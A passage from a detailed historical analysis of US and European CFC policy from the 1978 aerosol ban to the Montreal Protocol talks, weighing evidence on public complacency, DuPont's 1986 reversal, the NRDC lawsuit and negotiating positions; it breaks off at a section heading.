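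The aerosol ban was not much help as a model. Rabin thought it would be arbitrary to look for another product to ban just because its sales matched the growth EPA wanted to stop. He preferred to let the market decide which uses were worth keeping. Pielke says that in the earlier decision, the government dealt first with uses that had ready substitutes and put off the hard ones. On that view, the long gap after 1978 occurred because the remaining uses were harder to replace.

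The freeze would also have drawn more opposition. Rand expected companies to pay more than $1.5 billion for permits over ten years, even under fairly modest limits. EPA left open how it would distribute the permits. If it auctioned them, the money would go to the government. If it gave them to the CFC producers, the producers would receive a windfall at their customers' expense. If it gave them to the customers, it would have to judge the claims of thousands of firms.

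CFC producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the plan. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records hearings in Washington in July 1981 on how to protect small businesses, so some firms evidently still thought further rules were possible. The Alliance's opposition would have slowed the freeze whether or not the public still cared about spray cans.

Tradable permits eventually worked. Hammitt reports that EPA used them to carry out the Montreal Protocol with a staff of four, after expecting to need 32 people under conventional rules.

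### Press and public attention

Maxwell and Briscoe argue most directly that complacency set in after the ban. They write that public interest and media attention had "waned following the elimination of CFCs in aerosols", and that industry therefore hardly needed its new lobby. But they give no press counts or polls, and "following" could mean "because of" or just "after".

Pielke cites a count of newspaper stories on ozone depletion from the United Nations' official history of the issue. It covers newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1985. The New York Times printed about 20 stories in 1982. Ten leading newspapers together printed fewer than that in every other year of that period.

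These figures confirm that the press paid little attention after the ban, but they don't suggest that the ban was the reason. Coverage was already sparse in 1977, while the agencies were still preparing the rules, and the busiest year in the figures came four years after the rules appeared. Showing a drop would require figures for 1974 to 1976. Coverage was probably heavier then, since Maxwell and Briscoe report that the national media came in large numbers in 1975 when SC Johnson announced it would give up CFC propellants. If so, much of the decline in coverage came before the ban, as did much of the decline in CFC sprays.

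The count may also be too low. Ten leading newspapers, even if some were Chinese or Soviet, seem unlikely to have run fewer than 20 stories in 1978 about rules that affected so many household products. Perhaps the historians counted only articles mainly about ozone. Rabin, by contrast, wrote that in October 1980 "prime news coverage focused once again" on CFCs. His "once again" implies that coverage had lapsed, but also that a government proposal was enough to revive it for a while. The Christian Science Monitor's report on the freeze, though, was only a few sentences long and did not mention the aerosol ban.

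A comparison with other environmental problems also weakens the case against the ban. According to Allan Mazur, the American media gave prominent coverage to ozone depletion, climate change, rainforest destruction and species extinction between 1987 and 1990, after long neglecting all four, even though experts had known about them for years. The press had neglected the other three even though no popular ban made them look solved, so it could have neglected ozone without a ban too. The comparison is imperfect because ozone had been a major story in the mid-1970s, and the loss of interest still needs explaining. Boredom with a story that offered no new events would be enough to explain it.

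Polls are even scarcer than press counts. An earlier version of Pielke's essay, published by Dialogue Earth, acknowledges that the data on public opinion about ozone "are not comprehensive". In the poll he relies on, taken in December 1987 and January 1988, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern about it.

Pielke concludes that governments can act on a problem without strong public demand. If he is right, a drop in public pressure after 1978 would have mattered less than the complacency argument requires. But the poll is a weak test, because it took place three months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty may have made some people less worried. The issue's low rank is also poor evidence of how much politicians feared it. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of an ozone "hole" drew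 the public's attention in a way that a gradual decline never could have, and that this helped break the political deadlock.

Pressure could also come from specialists. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Peter Haas (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 and on UNEP and State Department files. He attributes much of the timing and strictness of CFC controls to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries, who supplied governments with information and won over individual decision-makers. They followed the research and had no reason to think the aerosol ban had ended the problem. If they mattered as much as Haas believes, public boredom would have been less of an obstacle to an agreement.

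### Whether anyone said the ban had solved the problem

There is little direct evidence that companies or politicians argued against new rules on the grounds that the ban had been enough. Such evidence would make the case that the ban caused complacency much stronger. The arguments that Rabin and Pielke report are about science. Rabin writes that the chemical industry wanted no further action until someone had measured a significant loss of ozone. He replied that by then emissions might already have passed a tolerable level. Pielke writes that in 1982 some members of Congress seized on a more reassuring Academy report to oppose regulation. Neither mentions anyone citing the aerosol ban as a reason to oppose new rules, though neither was looking for such statements.

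Many opponents had never accepted that CFCs were dangerous, so they would have felt safe even without a ban. Resources for the Future's *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion*, written about five years after the first warnings, remarks that the threat had attracted "more than its fair share of disbelievers".

A few sources hint that the ban reduced urgency. In August 1986 the Wall Street Journal ran an article, which Haas cites, under the headline "Ozone Demise Quickens Despite '78 Ban on Spray Propellant". The word "despite" makes sense only if readers remembered the ban and might have expected it to protect the ozone layer. Albritton also recalled that the problem had once seemed likely to take care of itself, although he was talking about falling production. This evidence shows that the ban could have reassured people, but not that anyone opposed or abandoned a rule because of it.

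EPA gave the public little encouragement to think the government had finished. Its October 1978 announcement described the aerosol rules as the beginning of a phaseout and left open the possibility of more rules, and Blum insisted in Oslo that the freeze would not be the last step. If people concluded that the government had finished anyway, they had more likely stopped paying attention to the agency than heard its message and disbelieved it.

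### The falling estimates of ozone loss

Rabin supported the freeze on the condition that nothing seriously undermined the credibility of the Academy's reports. The Academy soon undermined them itself.

The first revision, to about 10 percent, was based on new measurements of the speed of the relevant chemical reactions. Rabin traced the revision to a scientific workshop in Brussels in January 1981. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Academy studies in 1982 and 1983 then put the loss at only 2 to 4 percent.

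The later revision, to 2 to 4 percent, damaged EPA's case much more. An estimate of 10 percent was well within the Academy's 1979 margin of error and within the 10 to 17 percent range that scientists were giving when the government banned CFC aerosols. EPA could have defended a freeze on the same grounds as the ban. But 2 to 4 percent was below the 1979 range, so anyone who had trusted that range had reason to wonder whether the models were reliable at all. Officials who lost interest in CFCs in 1983 may simply have been responding to the Academy's reports.

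The aerosol ban did not cause the first of these revisions. The 16.5 and 10 percent estimates both assumed that the world would keep releasing CFCs at the 1977 rate, so the difference between them came from the chemistry used to calculate them.

Forecasts that allowed for growth depended heavily on how much CFC the world was expected to release. In one example from Haas, raising annual growth from 1.2 to 2.5 percent increased the projected harm to public health by 90 percent. World production fell until 1982, partly because of the ban, and this made low growth look plausible. The ban could therefore have made officials less worried by lowering the harm that forecasts projected. That would be a reasonable response to lower emissions, even if it proved mistaken once production began to grow again.

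### The change of administration

EPA published its notice four weeks before President Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan. An advance notice does not commit an agency to act, so the new administration could let the freeze lapse without having to repeal a rule or defend its decision in court.

Maxwell and Briscoe describe the Reagan administration as unsympathetic to the wider regulation that environmentalists and some EPA staff wanted. They do not establish who decided to drop the freeze or what reasons were given. But some EPA staff were evidently still pressing for controls after 1980, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban had made the agency complacent.

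The administration could not ignore the subject entirely, because the 1977 law still required EPA to act against unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. But the lower estimates gave officials who disliked regulation a respectable reason to decide that the danger did not meet that standard.

A public that had lost interest would have made the decision easier still. This is the most plausible role for complacency. Even if nobody believed the ban had solved the problem, it would have been enough that too few people noticed or complained when the freeze disappeared. But that wouldn't show that the ban caused their loss of interest.

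### What the order of events can settle

The dates below come mainly from NJIT, Rabin, and Maxwell and Briscoe.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1978 | Aerosol ban begins |
| Late 1979 | Academy estimates an eventual ozone loss of 16.5 percent |
| April 1980 | EPA announces a production freeze in Oslo |
| October 1980 | EPA publishes its advance notice |
| 13–15 January 1981 | Brussels workshop; new data suggest a loss of about 10 percent |
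| 20 January 1981 | Reagan takes office |
| July 1981 | Washington hearings on protecting small businesses |
| 1982–83 | Academy estimates fall to 2–4 percent |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| Spring 1986 | Environmental groups call for immediate cuts in CFCs |

EPA was still pressing for new rules in 1980. The slowdown came more than two years after the ban began, just as the other two causes appeared. This timing is evidence against complacency within EPA, but weaker evidence against complacency among the public. Public interest could have faded in 1979 without affecting policy until an administration that preferred not to act took office.

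The dates are less helpful for separating the effects of science and politics, because the Brussels workshop ended five days before Reagan's inauguration. The size of the revisions to estimated ozone loss helps a little. In 1981 the estimate had fallen only to a level at which an earlier government had been willing to ban aerosols, so the change of president better explains that year's inaction. By 1983 the scientific case had weakened so much that a president more willing to regulate might also have hesitated.

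Even if Carter had won, the freeze might not have survived. The agencies took 17 months to go from their first aerosol proposal in October 1976 to a final rule. At the same pace, the October 1980 notice would have led to a rule in March 1982. It would have been more complicated and expensive than the aerosol ban, with well-organised opponents. EPA would also have had to defend it in the year the Academy began to publish lower estimates.

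The revival of interest is a better test than the decline, because some of the possible causes stayed the same. In 1986 Reagan was still president and the aerosol ban was still in force. Yet Lee Thomas, Reagan's appointee as head of EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere, and agency officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. Maxwell and Briscoe credit the ozone hole with ending the stalemate. Growing CFC production and the new head of EPA must have helped too.

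So neither the ban nor Reagan's presidency prevented action once the danger looked serious again. Complacency could still have delayed action before 1985, and a frightening discovery would be likely to end it. But if the ban did reassure people, the effect was too weak to last more than about a year after the British report.

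## What company records show about industry's turn to global controls

American CFC producers lost nearly all of their largest market between 1973 and 1979, and for the next seven years they opposed any further controls. They began to support global controls in September 1986, four months after a federal court gave EPA a deadline to decide on new domestic rules. The timing suggests that the rules they expected influenced them more than the ones they already had. The aerosol ban still mattered because it had used up the cheapest ways to cut CFC use, which made any new American rule more expensive.

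### The lost aerosol market

DuPont, which sold its CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company could not raise prices in real terms because the loss of aerosol sales had left excess capacity. Their price and output figures come from the US International Trade Commission. Their account of events inside the company is based on information from DuPont officials, an unpublished manuscript by Irving Shapiro, a Harvard Business School case study and the trade press.

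The price figures are weaker evidence than they look, because prices that stayed flat in real terms kept up with inflation. Whether DuPont's profits suffered depends on its costs, and Maxwell and Briscoe give no cost or profit figures. They report that DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts and that cutting its manufacturing costs failed to restore profitability. That may well be true, but it seems to rest largely on the company's word.

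They also write that American manufacturers lost "an estimated 20% of the global market" because of the ban, but they give no source. The number is plausible as a measure of the sales that disappeared, since American sprays released about 136,000 metric tons of CFCs in 1977, equal to 19 percent of that year's reported world output of the two main CFCs.

But there is little sign that foreign producers took those sales. An American deodorant company that switched to butane stopped buying CFCs from anyone. CFCs were also expensive to ship relative to their price, so factories sold mostly to nearby markets. European output fell slightly in the years around the ban. Still, DuPont had reason to resent that ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their aerosol customers while it lost its own.

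Some of the loss came before the ban, because companies that stopped using CFC propellants in 1975 had already put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Even without the ban, DuPont would have ended the decade with unused production capacity, though less of it.

### The Alliance and the abandoned research

In the mid-1970s DuPont asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for better science, and pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It made a similar argument against EPA's 1980 plan and helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the lobby of producers and users. SourceWatch's *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy*, a page on a website critical of corporate lobbying, treats the group as a front for DuPont. But the users had their own reasons to join, since a limit on production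 would have raised the price they paid for CFCs.

DuPont explained its resistance to further rules in a public statement in September 1986. It had thought they could wait because any ozone loss would come slowly and because world production had stopped growing. It credited the halt in growth to the American aerosol controls and milder ones abroad.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence of the complacency effect from a company. DuPont treated the fall in production caused by the ban as a reason to put off the next step, though it did not claim that the ban had solved the ozone problem. Its explanation deserves some scepticism, because DuPont was justifying itself years later and had also asked for delay in 1975, when production had only just passed its peak. Since it wanted to wait whether production was high or low, it probably had some other reason for waiting.

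DuPont began looking for CFC substitutes before the ban. It identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Pielke. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts the company's spending on substitutes at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. In 1980 DuPont published its finding that several compounds were safe enough for the ozone layer and suitable for some existing uses, and then stopped work on substitutes.

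Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, blamed the market, writing that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Critics cited by SourceWatch say that DuPont stopped work on them because Reagan's election had removed the political pressure. Both explanations could be true, because customers would pay more for a refrigerant only if the law made them, and after 1980 such a law seemed unlikely.

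DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, concludes from the evidence that companies such as DuPont really did stop working on substitutes, rather than continuing in secret while telling regulators that nothing was available. She credits early American regulation with first prompting the search. The dates suggest that the prospect of regulation drove this work, since DuPont found HFC-134a two years before the ban and gave up when further rules began to look unlikely.

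The ban came too quickly for DuPont to commercialise a less harmful propellant of its own, so from the company's point of view, its first experience of CFC regulation was purely a loss.

### The lawsuit over the Clean Air Act

In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA for failing to regulate CFCs. The EPA plan that the Reagan administration had let lapse became evidence in the case. Colson and Kennedy (1987) explained the lawsuit to their colleagues at the State Department in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*.

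Section 157 of the Clean Air Act required EPA's administrator to propose rules for any substance that he judged could reasonably be expected to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger public health. In its 1980 notice, EPA had called CFC emissions a significant and growing threat. NRDC argued that this judgment obliged the agency to propose rules. EPA replied that newer research had superseded the science in the notice.

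The judge let the Alliance join the suit as a defendant on 1 March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. American industry was therefore already guarding against new domestic rules when the hole became news.

EPA and NRDC agreed on a timetable that December. The Alliance stayed neutral. Kennedy thought it may have done so to avoid conceding that the schedule left enough time for a sound decision. The court approved the settlement on 17 May 1986. EPA had to propose either a rule or a decision not to regulate by May 1987, and finalize its decision by that November. A later change moved these deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988.

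The order left EPA free not to regulate. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes State Department officials as fearing that, without a treaty, the courts would force the agency to cut American CFCs even if other countries did not cut theirs. For that to happen, EPA would have had to refuse to regulate, someone would have had to challenge the refusal, and an appeals court would have had to find it arbitrary, although judges usually defer to an agency's expertise. But Colson judged that a refusal would not survive, given how much EPA had already put on record about the danger. A company lawyer reading the same record could have expected some kind of rule, without knowing how strict it would be.

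Congress later added to the pressure. Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, briefed the deputy secretary of state on bills in both houses that would cut American CFCs by up to 95 percent. The Senate had just voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the negotiators to seek an automatic cut of at least half. Industry had reversed its position by then, so the bills and the resolution can only help explain why it kept its new position.

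### The reversal of September 1986

In June 1986, a month after the court order, two DuPont scientists began a review of the ozone question. Joe Steed was the Freon division's environmental manager, and Mac McFarland was an atmospheric scientist the company had hired a few years earlier. They used models like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they tested. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

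Steed was thinking about regulation as well as chemistry. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, he and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted decisively.

DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its position first. On 16 September the Alliance dropped what a State Department memo called its "total opposition to controls". According to a passage from the memo that Benedick attached to his briefing, the Alliance asked the government to work with other countries on "a reasonable global limit on the future rate of growth" of CFC production capacity. Ten days later DuPont announced its support for a treaty to limit worldwide emissions.

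Neither was asking for much. The Alliance's proposal would have let production keep growing, only more slowly, while EPA officials were talking about an immediate 85 percent cut. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, a DuPont spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* still saw no need for it to impose cutbacks, because CFCs posed "no imminent hazard". DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years to move to substitutes, while EPA favoured ten. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont accepted the treaty's 50 percent cut because a domestic law would probably have been stricter, and because American officials assured it that the terms would not favour European producers.

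Many of the companies that used CFCs were unhappy even with this. In April 1987 John McKirdy, who ran Dow Chemical's American polyurethane business, warned that a ban or limit "could be a disaster for our industry", according to a trade article read out at a later trial (McSpotlight, *Day 011*, 1994). That May, a member of Congress put into the record an article headed "Pressure From CFC User Industry May Force U.S. to Reassess Cutback", according to an index entry in GovInfo's *Ozone*. Unlike chemical producers, who could hope to sell the replacements for CFCs, foam makers could expect little except higher bills. The 1986 change was therefore mainly among producers, who brought the Alliance with them.

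### Profit, fear of regulation, or science

Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell, in a 1995 chapter on self-interest and environmental management, treat CFCs as a case where regulation could benefit the companies it regulated. Producers expected substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, so nobody would buy them while the old chemicals were freely available. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. The few large chemical companies able to make them would gain, with the costs spread thinly over many buyers.

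Producers could profit from a limit even before any substitute was ready, because scarcity would raise the price of CFCs. Hammitt notes that when the United States implemented the treaty, it gave existing producers and importers valuable production permits for free, based on their past market shares. Congress later taxed away part of this gain.

By 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon division was speaking publicly of "a billion-pound market". In 1986 and 1987, however, DuPont had argued for a slow transition without early cuts, whereas a company eager to sell expensive substitutes should have wanted CFCs to disappear quickly. It told the Los Angeles Times in September 1987 that it had spent $15 million on alternatives, presumably since restarting the research the year before, and that production was still five to seven years away. The manufacturers' figures show no production of the substitute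 HFC-134a until 1990, which casts doubt on European producers' suspicion that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

The prospect of new products probably made a treaty easier for DuPont to accept, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the company wanted one. DuPont's serious spending on them came after the treaty, with more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

DeSombre puts more weight on the threat of domestic law. Environmentalists were pressing for strict American rules. Firms that expected these rules to pass wanted their foreign competitors bound too, so they joined the environmentalists in asking for a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance one of "the green and the greedy". In its memo requesting authority to negotiate, the State Department similarly listed sparing American industry the disadvantage of cutting CFCs alone as one goal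 of an early agreement.

This explanation fits the timing best and also fits what happened next. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, had once called for a 95 percent cut in CFC production, but when he proposed domestic rules after Montreal, he settled for the treaty's 50 percent. Fay told reporters he was glad EPA had "stuck closely to the international accord", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The treaty had limited how strictly the United States would regulate his members, at least for the time being.

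Falkner focuses more on how companies shaped the controls than on why they accepted them. He argues that they had "technological power" because governments relied on them both to invent substitutes and to judge how soon these would be ready. He writes mostly about the years after 1987, but Secretary of State George Shultz was already relying on industry in this way during the talks. In June 1987, Shultz defended the proposed cuts to a sceptical colleague by citing "contacts with industry", which suggested that American companies could absorb a 20 percent cut with existing alternatives. They also suggested that the market would have enough time to develop new alternatives before a further 30 percent cut, which was eight to twelve years away.

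DuPont's technological power had limits. Electronics manufacturers switched from the solvent CFC-113 to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to develop a replacement. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

DuPont claimed to have followed the science. Its scientists' review in June 1986 supports this, and CFC production had begun to grow again. Yet in its public statement that September, DuPont argued that scientists might need decades to say how much growth was safe, so it would be prudent to limit emissions in the meantime. The statement cited no alarming discovery. DuPont wrote that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over twenty years and that models predicted serious losses only if emissions rose to three to five times their current level.

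DuPont's published explanation of its new policy did not mention the ozone hole. But a few months later, a DuPont spokesman quoted by the newsletter writer Peter Montague attributed the policy to the hole and to recent findings that CFCs destroy ozone. The spokesman may have been simplifying, but his explanation was more dramatic than the published one.

Later recollections need similar care. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect "one time that week". He may have been right, since Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had settled the commercial question in 1986. But they also report that DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had urged colleagues to announce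 the decision before a rival did, so that the company would get the credit. Three senators had also recently written to remind DuPont of its old pledge, although the company denied to reporters that the letter had influenced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

DuPont's opponents also had reputations to protect. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* credits the settlement with giving the group leverage at home and abroad, but it wrongly gives the deadline for EPA's decision as 1986; the court had set it for November 1987. About three decades afterwards, Lee Thomas told TIME that Reagan had supported environmental issues, especially once it was clear that business was on board and that alternatives had a market. His recollection is useful evidence that officials cared what industry thought, but it does little to explain why industry had changed its mind.

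Interviews are most reliable for events that other records can confirm, such as who carried out the 1986 review and who made the first announcement. They are much less reliable for deciding which motive mattered most, because a manager who remembers both the models and the lawsuit may not know whether either would have been enough on its own. DuPont officials also denied that expiring patents had affected their decision, and there is little evidence to check this against. Board minutes or profit forecasts from 1986 would help, but Maxwell and Briscoe cite none.

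### What the ban contributed

Losing the aerosol market does not seem to have been enough to make DuPont want global controls, and the ban probably stiffened its resistance at first. Around 1980, when DuPont's losses were recent and the American government was urging other countries to limit CFC production, the company organised against new rules. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont thought the government had acted on public fears that activists had distorted, and that its Freon business had been badly hurt as a result.

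The lost sales may have helped later by making CFCs less profitable and so easier to give up. But Hoechst, the largest German producer, evidently decided that CFCs were not worth defending even though it had not faced a national aerosol ban like the American one. By the late 1980s, Falkner writes, it was moving from low-profit bulk chemicals such as CFCs to more profitable specialties, and CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its revenue. In 1989 it promised to end production by 1995, and it became the first chemical company to stop. The comparison is imperfect because Hoechst acted after Montreal and under pressure from campaigners.

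The legal threat did not depend on the ban either. NRDC based its suit on the 1977 law and the 1980 notice, and it could have brought much the same case if CFC sprays had still been on sale. The ban made the threat more believable by showing that the United States would regulate alone, but with a court deadline approaching, companies hardly needed that evidence to take the threat seriously.

The ban had a larger effect on the cost of a new domestic rule. If CFC sprays had still been legal in 1986, EPA could have restricted them first, and companies could have complied cheaply. If consumers and manufacturers had kept abandoning CFC sprays at the pre-ban rate, sprays would still have accounted for about 45,000 metric tons of annual use in 1985. Eliminating that use could have achieved much of a first 20 percent cut. Because the sprays were already gone, a new rule would fall almost entirely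 on non-aerosol uses, where cuts were harder and foreign competition sometimes mattered more.

Shultz made a similar point in his June 1987 letter, writing that the worst outcome for American industry and consumers would be "unilateral U.S. controls added to our 1978 ban". He had reason to stress the danger because he was trying to persuade an administration suspicious of environmental rules. But his argument was sound, and it is the best evidence that the ban strengthened the competitive motive.

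American companies had few cheap cuts left after the ban, so a strict treaty would be expensive for them too. The ban therefore gave them a reason to prefer international rules to domestic ones, but also to keep the international rules mild. In September 1986 the Alliance asked for a limit on growth without any cuts, which suited both aims.

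## What the negotiating record shows about US credibility and bargaining

American delegates cited the aerosol ban during the treaty talks, but there is little sign that it changed any government's position. In 1985 the ban even gave the Europeans an argument against the United States, which was urging others to adopt a rule it already had. The 1987 treaty gave the Americans no credit for their earlier cut, while other countries could still make the same cut cheaply and count it toward their treaty obligations.

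### The European decision of 1980

The EC acted two years after the United States. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to ensure that, by the end of 1981, their companies cut the amount of CFC-11 and CFC-12 they put into spray cans by at least 30 percent from 1976 levels. It also imposed a capacity cap, which barred companies from expanding their capacity to make the two chemicals. Such a cap does not limit production or use until existing plants are running at full capacity.

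Rabin counted both measures among the responses to the American ban, and the timing fits. In a resolution published in June 1978, less than three months after the final American rules, the EC had first asked its members to prevent any growth in capacity (European Commission, 1979). American research also shaped the European debate. The European Commission's review of the new decision in June 1980 started from estimates by NASA and the US National Academy of Sciences (European Commission, 1980).

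But the decision required little beyond what was already happening. EC sales of CFCs for sprays had fallen from 176,914 tons in 1976 to 136,552 tons in 1979, before the Council adopted the decision. That 22.8 percent drop was three-quarters of the required cut. West Germany had already cut its use of CFCs in sprays by 27 percent. The capacity cap required even less in the short term, because European plants could make about 480,000 tons a year and made only 296,000 in 1980.

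The European Commission also explained why it did not want a cut well beyond 30 percent. CFC producers already had too much capacity, and sprays took 45 percent of their output, so a deeper cut was likely to cause "socio-economic problems". Its figures were more encouraging for the companies that filled the cans, showing that American production of spray cans had risen in 1978 for the first time in five years, just as the industry was giving up CFCs.

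The Europeans did not fully trust the American science either. British models predicted an ozone loss of 11 to 16 percent, close to the Academy's 16.5 percent. But British scientists doubted that such simple models, many of which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, could predict what would really happen. The Commission's scientific adviser, Guy Brasseur, concluded that it was reasonable to wait five years before deciding on CFCs, although he did not expect the problems with the models to be solved by then.

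When a member of Parliament asked in June 1980 whether the government would limit nonessential uses of CFCs, especially in sprays, the minister cited the agreement with Britain's European partners and did not mention the United States (Hansard, 1980). This short written answer is only weak evidence that Britain was not following the US, since a government may copy another without saying so.

The American ban probably helped to put CFCs on the European agenda, and may partly explain why the EC adopted any measure at all. The size of the aerosol cut is easier to explain by what European producers could bear. The following year, according to the European Commission (1981), the Council asked for proposals that would keep the cap and the existing aerosol cut, and allow for a larger cut. It also wanted the Commission to take part in talks on a global convention.

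### The Toronto Group

The United States did not lead those talks at first. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the draft convention that opened them in January 1982, and later a draft annex on controlling CFCs, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985). In 1983 these three countries joined with Canada and Switzerland in the Toronto Group, named after an informal meeting that Canada had hosted.

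The United States joined late that year. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) reports that mid-level EPA officials used a change in the agency's leadership to argue that the country should support the group because its own rules were similar. This is the clearest case of the ban helping American diplomacy, since an administration that disliked new regulation could support an international rule without imposing one at home. Still, the ban had been in force for five years by then, and the officials succeeded only once they had new superiors. Militello relies heavily on a book by Benedick, the chief American negotiator, so this account is largely one participant's version.

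In October 1984 the United States, Canada and the three Nordic countries proposed a joint draft that called for an 80 percent cut within four years, evidently in aerosol use. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984) summarises the debate but leaves most speakers unnamed. Some delegates complained that the pace was too fast and would impose unnecessary costs. Another replied that his own country had cut faster than this "without adverse effect". He may well have been the American delegate, as few other countries could have made that claim.

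One delegate used the American experience to argue against a treaty. An American study had found that substitutes saved considerable money with no significant loss of safety or convenience. If so, he suggested, companies might give up CFCs for profit and governments would not need a protocol. Others replied that markets did not work so automatically. According to Militello, European companies claimed instead that the Americans had lost money because of their rules. Opponents could therefore cite the ban as evidence that a treaty was unnecessary or expensive.

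Several delegates saw no need for a protocol. Forecasts of ozone loss had already fallen sharply, so the American example had to persuade governments that a cut was worth making as well as affordable.

### The deadlock before Vienna

By January 1985 the Toronto Group had revised its proposal to let each country choose one of four options, while the EC offered a single plan. The table below follows the summary in the European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985) and adds a column showing how much the sponsor had already done.

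| Plan | Main requirement | Sponsor's position in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto option 1 | Cut aerosol use and exports by 80 percent from the peak year | US had done this |
| Toronto option 2 | Ban nonessential aerosol use and exports | US had done this |
| Toronto option 3 | Cut aerosol use and exports by 70 percent from the peak year, and cap capacity | US had made the cut but had no cap |
| Toronto option 4 | Cut all CFC use by 20 percent from the peak year | US had apparently done this for the two main CFCs |
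| EC plan | Cut aerosol use by 30 percent from a reference year (1976 for the EC), and cap capacity | EC had done both |

The choice of the peak year mattered a great deal to the Americans because their use of CFCs had peaked in 1973 or 1974. They could count the whole decline in sprays, including the part before the ban. According to UNEP, the American delegate told the January meeting that the menu would "reward past action by Governments". The EC's choice of 1976 also gave it credit for its own earlier cuts.

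Each side could therefore accuse the other of proposing a treaty that would place no burden on the proposer. The European Commission called the menu "commercially inequitable" because countries choosing different options would gain different advantages, and "a multi-option to disaster" because the aerosol options allowed every other use of CFCs to grow.

The Commission supported this with a projection. If aerosol use stayed at its 1983 level and other uses grew by 3 percent a year, world production would reach 1.8 million tons before 2030, almost three times the 1983 figure. Ending all aerosol use of CFCs worldwide would have delayed that by only about four years, since nearly all the growth came from other uses. The Commission was right on this point, and an American delegate could hardly cite the US ban in reply, because the ban didn't restrict those other uses.

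The American delegate's criticism of the capacity cap was also sound. European plants were running at about 65 percent of capacity, so the EC could expand its output by half before the cap had any effect. The Commission itself estimated that this might take until 2000. If every producing country had adopted a cap with the same slack, world production could have risen to about a million tons, a level it would have reached around 2003 under the Commission's growth assumptions. The American delegate warned that irreparable damage might occur before the cap limited production. Once it did, countries would have to cut uses that were harder to replace than sprays.

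The two plans would have worked better together, because an aerosol cut would have reduced emissions soon and a cap would have limited later growth. Militello reports that the Toronto Group offered such a combination and that the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have required new regulation from everyone. Their refusal suggests that each country objected mainly to the cost of new rules, whatever it said about the other side's plan.

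The scientific arguments also shifted during the negotiations. In January the American delegate warned that ozone might decline suddenly once chlorine passed a critical level. According to Militello, European negotiators called this idea, which came from Harvard researchers, "alarmist". A month later the European Commission cited a Harvard paper on the same danger as a reason to adopt its own plan.

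The ban probably weakened the American position in these arguments. If the United States had frozen its total CFC production, as EPA proposed in 1980, the Commission could not have accused it of leaving the growing uses uncontrolled. The freeze would also have been stricter than the European cap, because it would have limited what factories actually made.

This probably didn't cost the Americans much support. The Commission had said in 1980 that deeper aerosol cuts would hurt its producers, so it had reason to oppose them no matter who proposed them. Benedick (2005) told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that company executives often served on European delegations. During the later protocol talks, he said, the Americans came across an official EC instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French CFC producer. Benedick was not a neutral observer, but if he was right, a less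 self-serving American proposal would have met much the same resistance.

At Vienna in March 1985, governments adopted the convention without any limits on CFCs. At the urging of the United States, they also agreed to resume talks with the aim of adopting a binding protocol in 1987. Governments avoided choosing between the two plans in the accompanying resolution. UNEP's *Revised Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) urged countries in the meantime to control their emissions by any means, including "controls on production or use", so the EC could cite its cap and the United States its ban.

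The deadlock may have been fortunate. A treaty based on the menu would have reduced emissions from European and Japanese sprays sooner, but a country that chose an aerosol option could have let its other CFC uses grow without limit. Governments might then have been slow to reopen negotiations.

### The move to all uses and the 1986 baseline

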